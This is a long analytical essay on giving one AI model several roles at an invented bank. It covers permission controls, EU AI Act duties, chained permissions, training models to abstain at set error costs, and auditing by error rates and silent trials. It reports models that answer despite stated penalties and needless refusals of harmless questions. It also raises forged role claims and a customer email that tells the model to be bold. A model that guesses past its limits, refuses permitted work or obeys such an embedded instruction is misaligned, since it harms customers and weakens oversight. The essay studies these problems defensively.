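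These controls can determine which actions the model takes, on which accounts, for what amounts and how often, but they can't improve its judgement. Because the model has permission to hold transfers, the access software lets it hold an honest one as easily as a fraudulent one. A cap of 200 holds an hour limits the damage from a fault, but it would also stop the model in the middle of a real attack. The controls do even less for the loan role, which only produces text for a loan officer, because no permission setting can ensure that the text is accurate.

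Someone must also decide what the limits should be. *AC4A* (2026) describes software that restricts agents to particular functions or parts of web pages, but leaves the choice of permissions to others. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* concludes that existing work on enforcement does not solve how to specify the policy. An authorization sheet can supply part of that policy, because its error costs give a reason to allow one action and forbid another.

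### Giving a general model a specific purpose

The AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the *provider*, broadly the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market. A firm that only uses the system is a *deployer* and has fewer duties. A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The class is easy to determine for a product built to score loan applicants, but harder if a bank buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to estimate the risk of default.

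If the chatbot's maker has clearly excluded such uses, the bank has changed the system's purpose. A firm that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can take on the provider's duties under Article 25. A firm can also take on those duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying one.

The result may differ if the maker advertises the chatbot as suitable for almost anything. The European Commission considers that the intended purpose of such a general-purpose system includes high-risk uses unless the maker consistently limits or excludes them. Ruling out credit scoring in the terms of service is not enough if the maker's sales examples promote it. In that case, the system was already high-risk when the bank bought it, and the maker is the provider. Two banks could therefore use similar chatbots in the same way but have different duties because the makers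 marketed them differently.

A bank that becomes the provider needs information that only the maker has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, requires the maker, as the original provider, to supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A cautious maker has good reason to specify that, which would leave the bank with the most duties and the least information. Another paragraph of Article 25 still requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify how the two provisions apply together.

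None of these duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly covered only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could launch its loan role in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it didn't significantly change the design. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), standards bodies had published one by October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

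The draft guidelines leave some room for treating roles separately. If a credit-scoring system also has other purposes, the assessment of whether it meets the high-risk requirements should cover only the high-risk purpose. The bank would not have to document its email sorting to the same standard, as long as the two roles were separate.

### When permitted roles add up to a forbidden one

Suppose a customer emails the invented bank to ask for a higher transfer limit and mentions that a sister's card was stolen. The model wrongly labels the email "reports fraud". In its second role, it reads the label in the customer's file, treats it as a sign that a criminal controls the account, and holds the customer's next three transfers. This triggers an old bank rule, written when people placed all the holds, that freezes any account with three holds in a day. The customer's bills then go unpaid. When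 the customer later applies for a loan, the model shows the loan officer a caution because of the missed payments.

Every step stayed within its authorization. The email role only added a label, the second role only delayed transfers, and the loan role only advised. Yet a misread email led to an account being frozen. Nobody decided to freeze it, and the sheet forbids the model to freeze accounts. The old rule made this worse by counting three holds as three separate judgements when all three came from one label.

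On the sheet, a wrong label costs €1. Suppose one wrong label in ten leads to three holds and a freeze, which together cost €2,150, including €2,000 to the customer for the freeze. The expected cost of a wrong label is then €1 plus a tenth of €2,150, or €216. If a missed fraud report still costs €100, the threshold for adding the label rises from 1% to 68%. A model that adds 1,000 wrong labels a month would do €216,000 of harm, compared with the bank's estimate of €1,000.

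Reviewing permissions one at a time would not reveal this. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore defines an agent's *effective autonomy* to include the actions of every agent it can influence. To find those agents, a firm draws a map with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The firm keeps only the arrows whose potential influence reaches a threshold it has chosen.

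The measure of influence depends on how far apart the agents' permissions are in the organization. Parisel arranges the firm's resources in a tree, with the whole firm at depth 0 and, for example, its departments at depth 1. If the smallest unit containing two different resources is at depth D, the distance between them is 2<sup>−(2D+1)</sup>. This is 1/2 for resources in different departments and 1/8 for resources that share a department but no smaller unit. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. When a shared resource links two agents, the first agent's influence on the second is the greatest distance between anything the first may write and anything the second may read.

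On such a map, the link from email sorting to holding transfers would stand out, because it runs from customer service to payments and scores at least 1/2. The link from holds to the freezing rule stays within payments and scores at most 1/4, so a bank that set its threshold at 1/2 would miss it. The bank might also leave the freezing rule off the map, since the rule is ordinary software and not an AI agent. Parisel presents the map as a way to screen for possible risks, so an arrow does not show that any harm has occurred. The map may not be able to give an exact answer, because Parisel cites an older result in computer security showing that it is generally hard to determine whether someone can acquire a right through a series of permitted steps.

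The most thorough remedy is to grade the whole chain as one role. The bank would write a sheet for "freeze accounts because of an email", with its own cost of error, threshold and owner, and test the chain from the first step to the last. The draft EU guidelines similarly treat several AI systems as a single high-risk system if together they materially influence a decision about a person in a high-risk use, even if some would be exempt on their own. Email sorting could therefore become part of a high-risk system once its labels affect loan estimates. The status of the holds is less clear, because the draft keeps fraud detection outside the credit-scoring category when its output feeds a credit assessment.

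Grading whole chains takes a lot of testing. A bank with 20 roles has 380 possible links from one role to another and 6,840 possible chains of three. Most will not exist, but someone has to check which do, and a change to one role means retesting every chain it belongs to. Serious failures at the end of a chain are also rarer than errors in its first step, so finding them takes more test cases. If the model mislabels 1% of emails and a tenth of those errors lead to a freeze, the bank has to run about 10,000 emails through all the steps to see ten wrongly frozen accounts. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on the combined effect of an agent's actions among the main gaps in current authorization systems.

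The strictest grade also extends to harmless work. Email sorting now needs a 68% threshold or a person to confirm each fraud label, so the bank loses much of the time it hoped to save. The bank may do better to break the chain, for example by having the freezing rule count only holds that an analyst has confirmed. A wrong label could still lead to three holds, but if the analyst confirms none of them, the label's expected cost falls to €16 and the threshold to 14%. But the bank would be slower to freeze accounts that criminals had taken over.

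## Training one model to behave differently in different roles

The invented bank's authorization sheet sets different error limits for each of the model's roles, but the model is never given the sheet. The simplest way to make the model suit a role is to state the costs of errors in its instructions, such as the cost of a wrong hold and the cost of a missed fraud. This works only if the model's decisions change when the stated costs change.

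### Telling a model what a mistake costs

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024, two each from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU (57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt stated how many points a right answer earned and a wrong one lost, and that refusing scored zero.

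In the most extreme condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions on GPQA. When a right answer earned eight points and a wrong one lost one, a blind guess among four options would earn 1.25 points on average, but models still refused some questions.

The models seemed to struggle to combine three tasks: answering the question, estimating how likely the answer was to be right, and weighing the points. They could do the arithmetic, since they refused 93% to 99% of the time when Wu and colleagues replaced the science question with a bare gamble under the same all-loss condition. In one sampled response, a model put its confidence at 95% with an eight-point penalty, calculated that answering would earn 0.55 points on average, and answered. In another, a model started from the same figures but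 concluded, without doing the calculation, that the penalty was too large.

Giving each task its own prompt helped when wrong answers were heavily penalized. With one point for a right answer and minus eight for a wrong one, the average score on MMLU rose from −0.36 to 0.01, where 1 means every answer was right. On GPQA it rose from −3.47 to −1.31, still far below the zero a model would get by refusing every question. When the penalty was small, separate prompts lowered average scores, probably because the models refused too often. An organization might therefore use separate prompts only in roles where errors have serious consequences. Listing the three tasks in a single prompt did not reliably help.

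Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty more widely, from 1 to 100, on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. But no model declined any of the 1,273 medical questions at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. They almost never declined school maths problems either. The exception was GPQA, where GPT-4o declined 4.9% of questions with no penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. The rates for most other models changed less.

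Some models identified the risk and answered anyway. Given a maths problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 noted that the wording was ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong figure. Training is a plausible cause. If a model was trained on thousands of problems where declining was never rewarded, one sentence in a prompt is unlikely to make it start declining.

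### Costs the model has to judge for itself

Most users never state a penalty, so a general model has to judge from the question how much an error would matter. UtilityBench, by Lei and colleagues, measures how well models do this. A model should answer half of its 15,000 questions and refuse the rest, for example because they lack essential information or rest on a false premise. Each question has its own penalty for errors, which the prompt doesn't mention. The 20 models tested include GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3 to 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, all newer than those in the two studies above but a generation behind the latest.

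More accurate models did not reliably score better when some errors counted more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for GPT-5, but it refused only 62.4% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 79.6% for GPT-5. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights errors this way, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730 and GPT-5 scored 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, although it answered only 61.7% of the answerable questions correctly.

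Two questions illustrate the difference. The first asks for the best treatment for a woman with trembling hands but gives no diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol named a drug, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused to answer. The second describes two drinks as cocktails and asks what kind of drink they both are, and Gemini refused to answer that too.

Those results come from each model's lowest reasoning setting. Lei and colleagues retested four models with more reasoning, which made them more accurate but also more likely to answer questions they should have refused. For Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, the second effect outweighed the first, and its score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. The other three models' scores changed little or improved slightly.

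The prompting experiments suggest that it is easier to make a model more cautious in general than to make it cautious only when it should be. Telling the models to answer only if they had enough information and confidence raised all four models' scores, by 0.07 to 0.13. Telling them to first consider the real-world consequences of a mistake raised two models' scores by 0.10 and 0.14 but hardly changed the other two. General caution helps more on this test than it would in most jobs, because the model should refuse half of the test's questions, and most jobs don't require refusing that often.

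The best model also depends on the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. The ranking changed little when this penalty was between a quarter of its default value and twice the default. It changed substantially at eight times the default, and GPT-5.6 Sol moved up because it leaves fewer answerable questions unanswered. A bank might therefore prefer one model for routine queries and another for tax advice.

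### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a sentence in the prompt can't override what a model learned in training, the obvious remedy is to change the training. Many models learn to reason by *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. A right answer usually scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0, so the training rewards guessing, as accuracy-based tests do.

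Mohamadi and colleagues propose *Reinforced Hesitation*, which gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The penalty λ is the same as L in the earlier threshold formula, so a model should answer when it is at least 50% sure if λ = 1, and at least 91% sure if λ = 10.

They first trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy had a fixed penalty for wrong answers. The copy with no penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined to answer. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% of answers were wrong, and the copies declined far more hard puzzles than easy ones. The copy with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle.

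The timing of the test matters too. Early in training, the copy with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but later settled at about 10%. A team that stopped at the 97% peak would have concluded that the penalty was too high.

The approach also worked with the larger Qwen3.5-4B on harder competition problems from MATH. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.3% and lowered right answers by less than one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but the model declined a third of the problems and got only 62.9% right. Compared with the copy trained at a penalty of 5, it got 19 percentage points fewer right and 2.5 points fewer wrong. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does only five times as much, so neither copy suits both roles.

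Training a model to be cautious doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. On medical exam questions, a Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty got half the answers wrong. With a penalty of 5, it answered only 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. With a penalty of 10, it declined nearly all of them. That result is useful to an organization because it shows that the model isn't good enough for a role where errors are so serious.

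### One model that reads the penalty from its prompt

A bank that uses AI in 20 roles would rather train one model than 20. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained a single model on MATH. For each problem, they drew a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random, stated it in the prompt and applied it in the scoring.

This copy abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points. That is about 24% of the 34-point range across the separately trained specialists.

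The proposed explanation is that the model can do fairly well by ignoring the stated penalty. Its average score is then the same as if every problem carried the average penalty, 3.6. Behaving as if the penalty were always 3.6 is a reasonable compromise, and it is simpler to learn than how the required confidence changes with the penalty. The changing penalties then mostly add noise to the scores. Consistent with this, a copy trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the copy that was told its penalty. However, the experiment used only one model and one collection of problems, and the researchers call better conditioning on the penalty an open problem.

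Terven and colleagues had a similar result when they trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% should make a model much more selective, but it reduced the share of questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points. The share fell by 2.2 points in a control group where the prompts included varying thresholds but the scoring always used the same one. Scoring by the stated threshold therefore did not visibly make the model more sensitive to that threshold.

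They also identify a weakness in the training signal. Training compares several responses to the same question, and under their scoring rule a higher threshold lowers the score of every answer by the same amount. If all the responses are answers, raising the threshold doesn't change how they compare, so the model gets no signal that declining would have been better.

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating confidence targets in tests. This would reveal whether a model adapts to the targets, but these results show that training on them doesn't guarantee that it will. Mohamadi and colleagues note that another team's model, also trained with a target in its prompt, did not adapt either.

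A more recent method worked much better. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained one Qwen3-4B model with five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and declining scored c, which rose from 0 to 0.8 as the instructions became more cautious. The average score for answering equals the probability of being right, so at c = 0.8 the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

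The method, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, and its corrections weaken as one kind of response takes over. A model that nearly always declines produces few right answers to learn from, so it can get stuck. GracefulRL instead maximizes

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log P(not wrong).

The logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so a rare right answer has a strong effect on training. Using the logarithm seems to matter more than the wording of the instructions. When Arora and colleagues used the same five instructions but maximized an average score, the model eventually stopped declining almost entirely, even though they kept adjusting the reward for declining based on the model's success rate.

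Even so, the most cautious setting is less cautious than its reward implies. The boldest setting got at most 20.9% of the AIME problems right, so the most cautious got at most 17.8%. It got 8.9% wrong, which means at least a third of its answers were errors. A model that answered only when at least 80% sure would be wrong at most a fifth of the time. Declining every problem would have earned an average reward of 0.80, and the model averaged at most 0.76.

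The formula may be part of the reason. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem is below c, and it can choose only how often to attempt it. The formula's value is then highest when the model attempts the problem often enough to be wrong with probability 1 − c, here 20%, even though declining every time would earn a higher average score. GracefulRL therefore shows that one model can change its caution greatly on instruction, but an organization can't assume that c sets the threshold it wants. The AIME results also lack a comparison with separately trained specialists, so they can't be compared directly with the 24%.

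GracefulRL also suits tasks in which a model takes many steps and can't undo a mistake. Arora and colleagues tested this with Minesweeper, a game where uncovering a mine loses the game. A model trained without a reward for stopping safely won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. Another copy, trained with half the reward of a win for surviving without finishing, won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The first model hit far more mines late in the game, when it was less likely to win and a safe move earned nothing. An agent rewarded only for finishing its work may also take bigger risks when the work is going badly.

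### Keeping the threshold outside the model

In all these methods, the model learns to decline. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that this is fragile. If a model's answers lose points on average, training pushes it to decline more often, including on questions it could answer. A common safeguard penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. But the penalty's effect on training weakens along with the reward signal as the model approaches total refusal, so it can't bring the model back.

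The collapse can look like progress, since the average score rises towards zero as the model stops answering. In experiments, a small language model began within ten training steps to refuse questions that it could still solve. The proofs rely on a simplified account of how a model decides to answer, which ordinary language models don't fully match, so the experiments are the better evidence.

Che and colleagues also found that a common training method, which rescales scores within each group of attempts, can erase the penalty the designer chose. If a group contains one wrong answer and the rest are refusals, that answer gets the same rescaled score whether its penalty was 2 or 200. A penalty of 4.5, meant to require 82% confidence, then works like a penalty of 1, which requires only 50%. A bank that had estimated its error costs would therefore get a different confidence threshold from the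 one it calculated.

The proposed fix is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence. Software outside the model then compares that confidence with the role's threshold and decides whether to use the answer. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) trains models to report useful confidence. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the square of the difference between that score and the stated confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. With 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores −0.01. On average, a model scores best by reporting its true chance of being right.

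Mohamadi and colleagues used MATH to compare their specialist models with a single RLCR model that had thresholds applied outside it. The table shows the share of all problems that each model got right and wrong. The models declined to answer the rest.

| Penalty | Confidence required | Specialist: right | Specialist: wrong | RLCR model: right | RLCR model: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
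| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 87.3% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 80.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 80.9% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 42.7% | 2.6% |

The RLCR model did about as well as the specialists when the penalty for errors was low. At a penalty of 10, it made about as many errors as the specialist but got 20 points fewer right. With perfectly calibrated confidence and the same underlying answers, the two designs would make identical decisions, so the gap reflects imperfect training rather than an inherent flaw in applying the threshold outside the model. The rival method's developers also made this comparison themselves.

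Raising the RLCR model's threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, which suggests that its reported confidence rarely fell between those values. In a more extreme case from Arora and colleagues, a smaller RLCR model reported only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Before relying on an outside threshold, an organization should check that the model's reported confidence varies enough around it.

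A separate component can also supply the confidence score. Terven and colleagues left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained a *selector*, a second version of the model that judges whether an answer is right. The selector released answers to more trivia questions than the calibrated filter described earlier (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of those answers were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). On the second collection of questions, the share of released answers that were wrong fell from 63.6% to 43.0%, but never answering would still have scored higher. A selector's scores therefore need to be calibrated for each role, like any other confidence score.

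### Choosing a design

An organization can train a specialist for each role, train one model to follow an instruction about its role, or use one calibrated model and set the thresholds outside it.

Specialist models, each trained for one role, are the best-supported option for roles where the cost of error is high. An organization can test each one on its own and leave it unchanged when the cost of error changes in another role. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model for many levels of risk and compares it with an "oracle" that has a separately trained model for every level. But a specialist has to be retrained whenever its role's cost of error or the underlying model changes. The training also needs problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics but not in work such as writing discharge summaries.

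Specialists can work in sequence, starting with the most cautious and passing each declined problem to the next, bolder one. On MATH, a sequence of all five got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. It also got 10.0% wrong, almost as many as the specialist with no penalty, because the problems the cautious models declined eventually reached that one. This is reasonable for homework help, but where errors are serious, the declined problems should go to a person instead.

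A model that follows an instruction about its role is easier to maintain, and it can adjust its behaviour throughout a long task. This matters in a game like Minesweeper, where confidence in a final answer would come too late to prevent a bad move. But this design has failed more often than it has worked, and the best result so far comes from a small model solving maths problems. The organization also has to test the model at every level of caution it plans to use.

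Thresholds set outside the model are the easiest to change and audit. In Elkan's card example, the right threshold depends on the size of the payment. Software can calculate it for every amount, but no bank could train a specialist model for each one. Most organizations also buy their models instead of training them, and a buyer can often calibrate a score or add a selector without access to the model's training. The main weaknesses are that calibration may fail on unfamiliar cases and that the method needs a distinct output to accept or reject.

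For most organizations, thresholds set outside the model are the sensible starting point. A specialist model may be worth its cost in a busy role where errors are expensive and answers can be checked. An instruction to be careful is easy to add to either, but current evidence suggests it shouldn't be the only limit.

### Permissions, written rules and unverified roles

Roles also differ in what information their users may receive. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a model to give restricted knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret key. Anyone who obtains the key gets the same access. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) train add-on modules on separate sets of restricted data and activate only those that the user is entitled to. This approach is safer in principle, because clever wording can't extract data from a module that isn't active,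 but it relies on access control outside the model to identify the user.

Developers also publish rules on how their general models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for special caution about destructive actions, since mistakes can spread further when the model works autonomously. It advises that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for particular care in expressing uncertainty when one wrong detail could have serious consequences. They also include guidance that models acting on a user's behalf should limit side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse.

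These rules follow the same logic as grading by error cost, but they leave the model to judge the stakes, and UtilityBench suggests that models do this unevenly. Somebody has to give the invented bank's model the facts that a hold ends after two hours and that three holds trigger a freeze. General rules are a useful minimum for situations nobody anticipated, but the bank should still supply its own limits for the roles it has authorized.

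However a model is trained, it can't confirm a role stated in a prompt without outside verification. A user can falsely claim to be a pharmacist, or say that the answer is for a quiz when it isn't. Anthropic's constitution advises more scrutiny of requests to loosen the model's behaviour than of requests to be more careful. That makes sense because a false claim that a task is dangerous usually leads to an unnecessary refusal, while a false claim that it is harmless can remove a safeguard.

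Verification matters more when a model adjusts its caution on instruction. With Arora and colleagues' model, changing one sentence of the prompt raised the share of AIME problems it got wrong almost ninefold. The bank's software should therefore write that sentence based on the login for the role, and customers should not be able to edit it. The bank would also need to test what happens when a customer's email tells the model to be bold, because the model reads the email and the software's instruction in the same prompt.

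## Auditing autonomy role by role

Whatever method an organization uses to control a model's caution, it has to check that the model stays within the error limits for each role. The number of cases it must check rises steeply as the limits get stricter.

### How much evidence a grade needs

A model with error rate e has a probability of (1 − e)<sup>n</sup> of getting n independent cases right. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for e gives the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, after n cases with no errors. When the error rate is small, this limit is about 3/n.

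| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no errors | Time at 50 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Under a day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 16 years |

Small tests therefore prove little about how often a system fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Some developers let an AI agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. Ten cases are too few to tell a poor agent from an excellent one, though 25.9% is not the chance that the next action will fail.

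The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the role's future work. A hundred scans from one machine may all test the same weakness. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives more conservative bounds that allow for doubts about independence.

A reported error rate of 0% also means little if the developer doesn't say how many cases it tested or how it chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several AI developers and found that they counted different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, which reveal little about other tasks.

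The roles where errors do the most harm are the hardest to test because they need the lowest error rates and often have the fewest cases. A bank can check thousands of emails in a week, but a warship's crew may never face a real missile attack. The supplier will also probably replace the model long before 16 years of testing end.

Simulation can supply the missing cases, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, cautions that it is useful only as far as testers can trust the simulator. Suppose a simulator reproduces 99.9% of real situations faithfully and omits the rest. A model that makes no errors in 300,000 simulated cases could still fail in every omitted situation, so its real error rate could be about 1 in 1,000. Simulation is better for finding faults than for estimating error rates. For example, testers can send hundreds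 of simulated airliners past a missile defence system.

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they reveal problems sooner. If a person has to approve each action, every error that person catches shows what the model would have done alone. But auditors can't estimate how often disasters would occur from near misses unless they know what share would have ended badly, and that share is hard to estimate without disasters to count.

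### The errors each role hides

When a model's role is only to flag cases, people rarely learn what it missed, because nobody looks at the cases it does not flag. An auditor can check a random sample of them, but misses may be very rare. The payment detector described earlier left 989,110 of a million payments unflagged, and 100 of those were fraudulent. An auditor who checked 3,000 at random would probably find no fraud. That result would be compatible with almost 1,000 missed frauds, more than the 900 the detector caught.

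Checking more of the cases just below the cut-off helps the auditor find misses. In the same example, about 40,000 payments fall between the middle and loose cut-offs, and 70 of them are fraudulent. Checking 5,700 of those payments would find about ten frauds, whereas finding ten among all the unflagged payments would take nearly 100,000 checks. The auditor still needs a random sample of the rest, because the detector may have given some frauds a very low score. Some misses eventually become known anyway, as when a customer reports a fraud or a cancer appears between screenings.

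When a model's role is to block things, its operator rarely learns which blocks were wrong. A bank can find out by letting through a small random share of the payments its fraud detector would have blocked. At the strict cut-off, the detector blocks 600 frauds and 500 honest payments. A random tenth of these would include about 60 frauds and 50 honest payments, enough to estimate that 45% of blocks are wrong, give or take nine percentage points. If the average fraud is $500, the test costs up to $30,000.

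The sample of suspect payments that the bank lets through is also useful if the bank retrains the detector on its own records. Without the sample, those records would show outcomes only for payments the detector had allowed, and the new version could keep making the same wrong blocks. However, nobody should let through a tenth of suspected attacks on a hospital's network. When releasing one case could do serious harm, investigators can instead examine a random sample of blocks while the blocks stay in place.

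A strike may destroy the evidence that it was a mistake. The wreck of a vehicle may not show who was inside, and the unit that chose the target has a motive to believe it chose well. Before the weapon hits, the armed forces should therefore store the images, the model's version and scores, and what the operator saw. Investigators from outside the unit can compare these records with sources the unit didn't use, such as hospital records and witnesses. They should also examine a random sample of strikes that drew no complaints, because the people who would have complained may be dead. In wartime, investigators often can't reach the site, so estimates of the error rate will remain uncertain.

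### Promotion and withdrawal

A *silent trial* is the safest way to gather evidence before giving a model more autonomy. The model runs on real cases in its intended setting, but nobody acts on its outputs, much like simulation mode in network security. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) notes that hospitals can also use silent trials to choose risk thresholds.

In 2024 Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months, hid them from clinicians and compared them with the actual outcomes. A trial of that size would be small for a role that involves detecting rare conditions. If 1% of patients had the condition,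 the trial would include only about ten cases. Even if the model caught all ten, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%.

Hospitals run these trials in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found no formal guidelines for conducting such trials. In the UK, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that one such trial informed the software's settings and formal safety case.

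Staff don't see the model's outputs during a silent trial, so the trial can't show whether they would follow bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* therefore proposes following a silent trial with studies of clinicians using the model, then a randomized trial, then continued monitoring. The developers must not change the model during the silent trial.

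An organization can then release the model in stages, for example to 1% of cases, then 10%, then all of them. It also has to choose which answers the model may release without review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method in which experts grade answers from a pilot and the organization uses the grades to compare possible release rules. The experts must grade answers that each rule would release, because the error rate among those answers may be quite different from the rate among all answers. Comparing many rules on the same grades makes it likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method tests them together and corrects for this.

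A bank that tests many roles has a similar problem. If 20 roles were all just over their error limits, testing each at 95% confidence would still pass one of them on average.

A high approval rate is weak evidence for promotion, because promotion removes the reviewer whose approvals produced it. The organization needs to know how often things would go wrong without review, and the record only covers work done under review. Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software that controls when agents may act alone, acknowledge that their own records have this weakness. The approvals may also include errors. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers catch errors at that rate, 299 approvals in a row rule out only error rates above about 7%, rather than above 1%. A better test is for someone else to check a sample of the model's original outputs, including any that the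 reviewer corrected or rejected.

Taneja and Weber's rule also restarts the count after every rejection, so an agent that fails 10% of the time would eventually get 29 approvals in a row, even though that streak is supposed to rule out a 10% failure rate. By their calculation, this would take about 202 reviews on average. An organization should instead fix the number of cases in advance and count all the errors. For the most severe actions, such as deleting a code repository, Taneja and Weber propose that no record should be good enough for promotion, because a clean record doesn't make the damage reversible.

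Withdrawing permission should take much less evidence than granting it. Suppose a role tolerates one error in 1,000 cases and handles 1,000 cases a month, and someone later verifies them all. If the model is just within its limit, it will make four or more errors in only about 2% of months. If its error rate rises to five in 1,000, it will make that many in nearly three months out of four. It would therefore be reasonable to suspend permission for the role after four errors in a month.

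This doesn't work if the limit is one error in 100,000, because at the same volume a model within that limit could make one error every eight years. The organization has to watch for earlier signs, such as more unfamiliar inputs or more corrections by staff. It should also suspend the role after a single serious error, since a model within its limit would have only a 1% chance of making one in its first 1,000 cases.

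Suspending a model is practical only if people can take over its work, so a bank that gives a model more autonomy and then dismisses its fraud analysts will find it very hard to suspend the model. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how healthcare organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

### When one update changes every role

When several roles share a model, an update puts the test results for every role out of date at once. The new version may be better overall but worse in one role, much as GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate than GPT-5 but worse at declining.

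The organization therefore has to re-test each role on its own cases, as Stanford does for its fixed automations. It can save work by running the old and new versions on the same cases. If people have already confirmed the old version's answers to 3,000 cases and the new version differs on 40, they only need to judge those 40. This works well for labels and holds but less well for drafts, whose wording nearly always changes.

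*Version pinning* means keeping a role on a specific version of the model until a newer one passes that role's tests. The bank could move email sorting to the new version within days and leave loans on the old one for months. If each of 20 re-tests has a 5% chance of failing a version that is good enough, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail it. Without pinning, one failure would delay the update for all 20 roles.

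A pinned model version keeps its known faults, and the supplier will eventually stop offering it. The role's owner needs to know the withdrawal date early enough to finish re-testing. The rest of the system can also change while the model stays the same. *Physical AI* points out that changing how much of its past observations a robot receives alters the system that testers evaluated. At a bank, a new prompt, tool or database could have the same effect.

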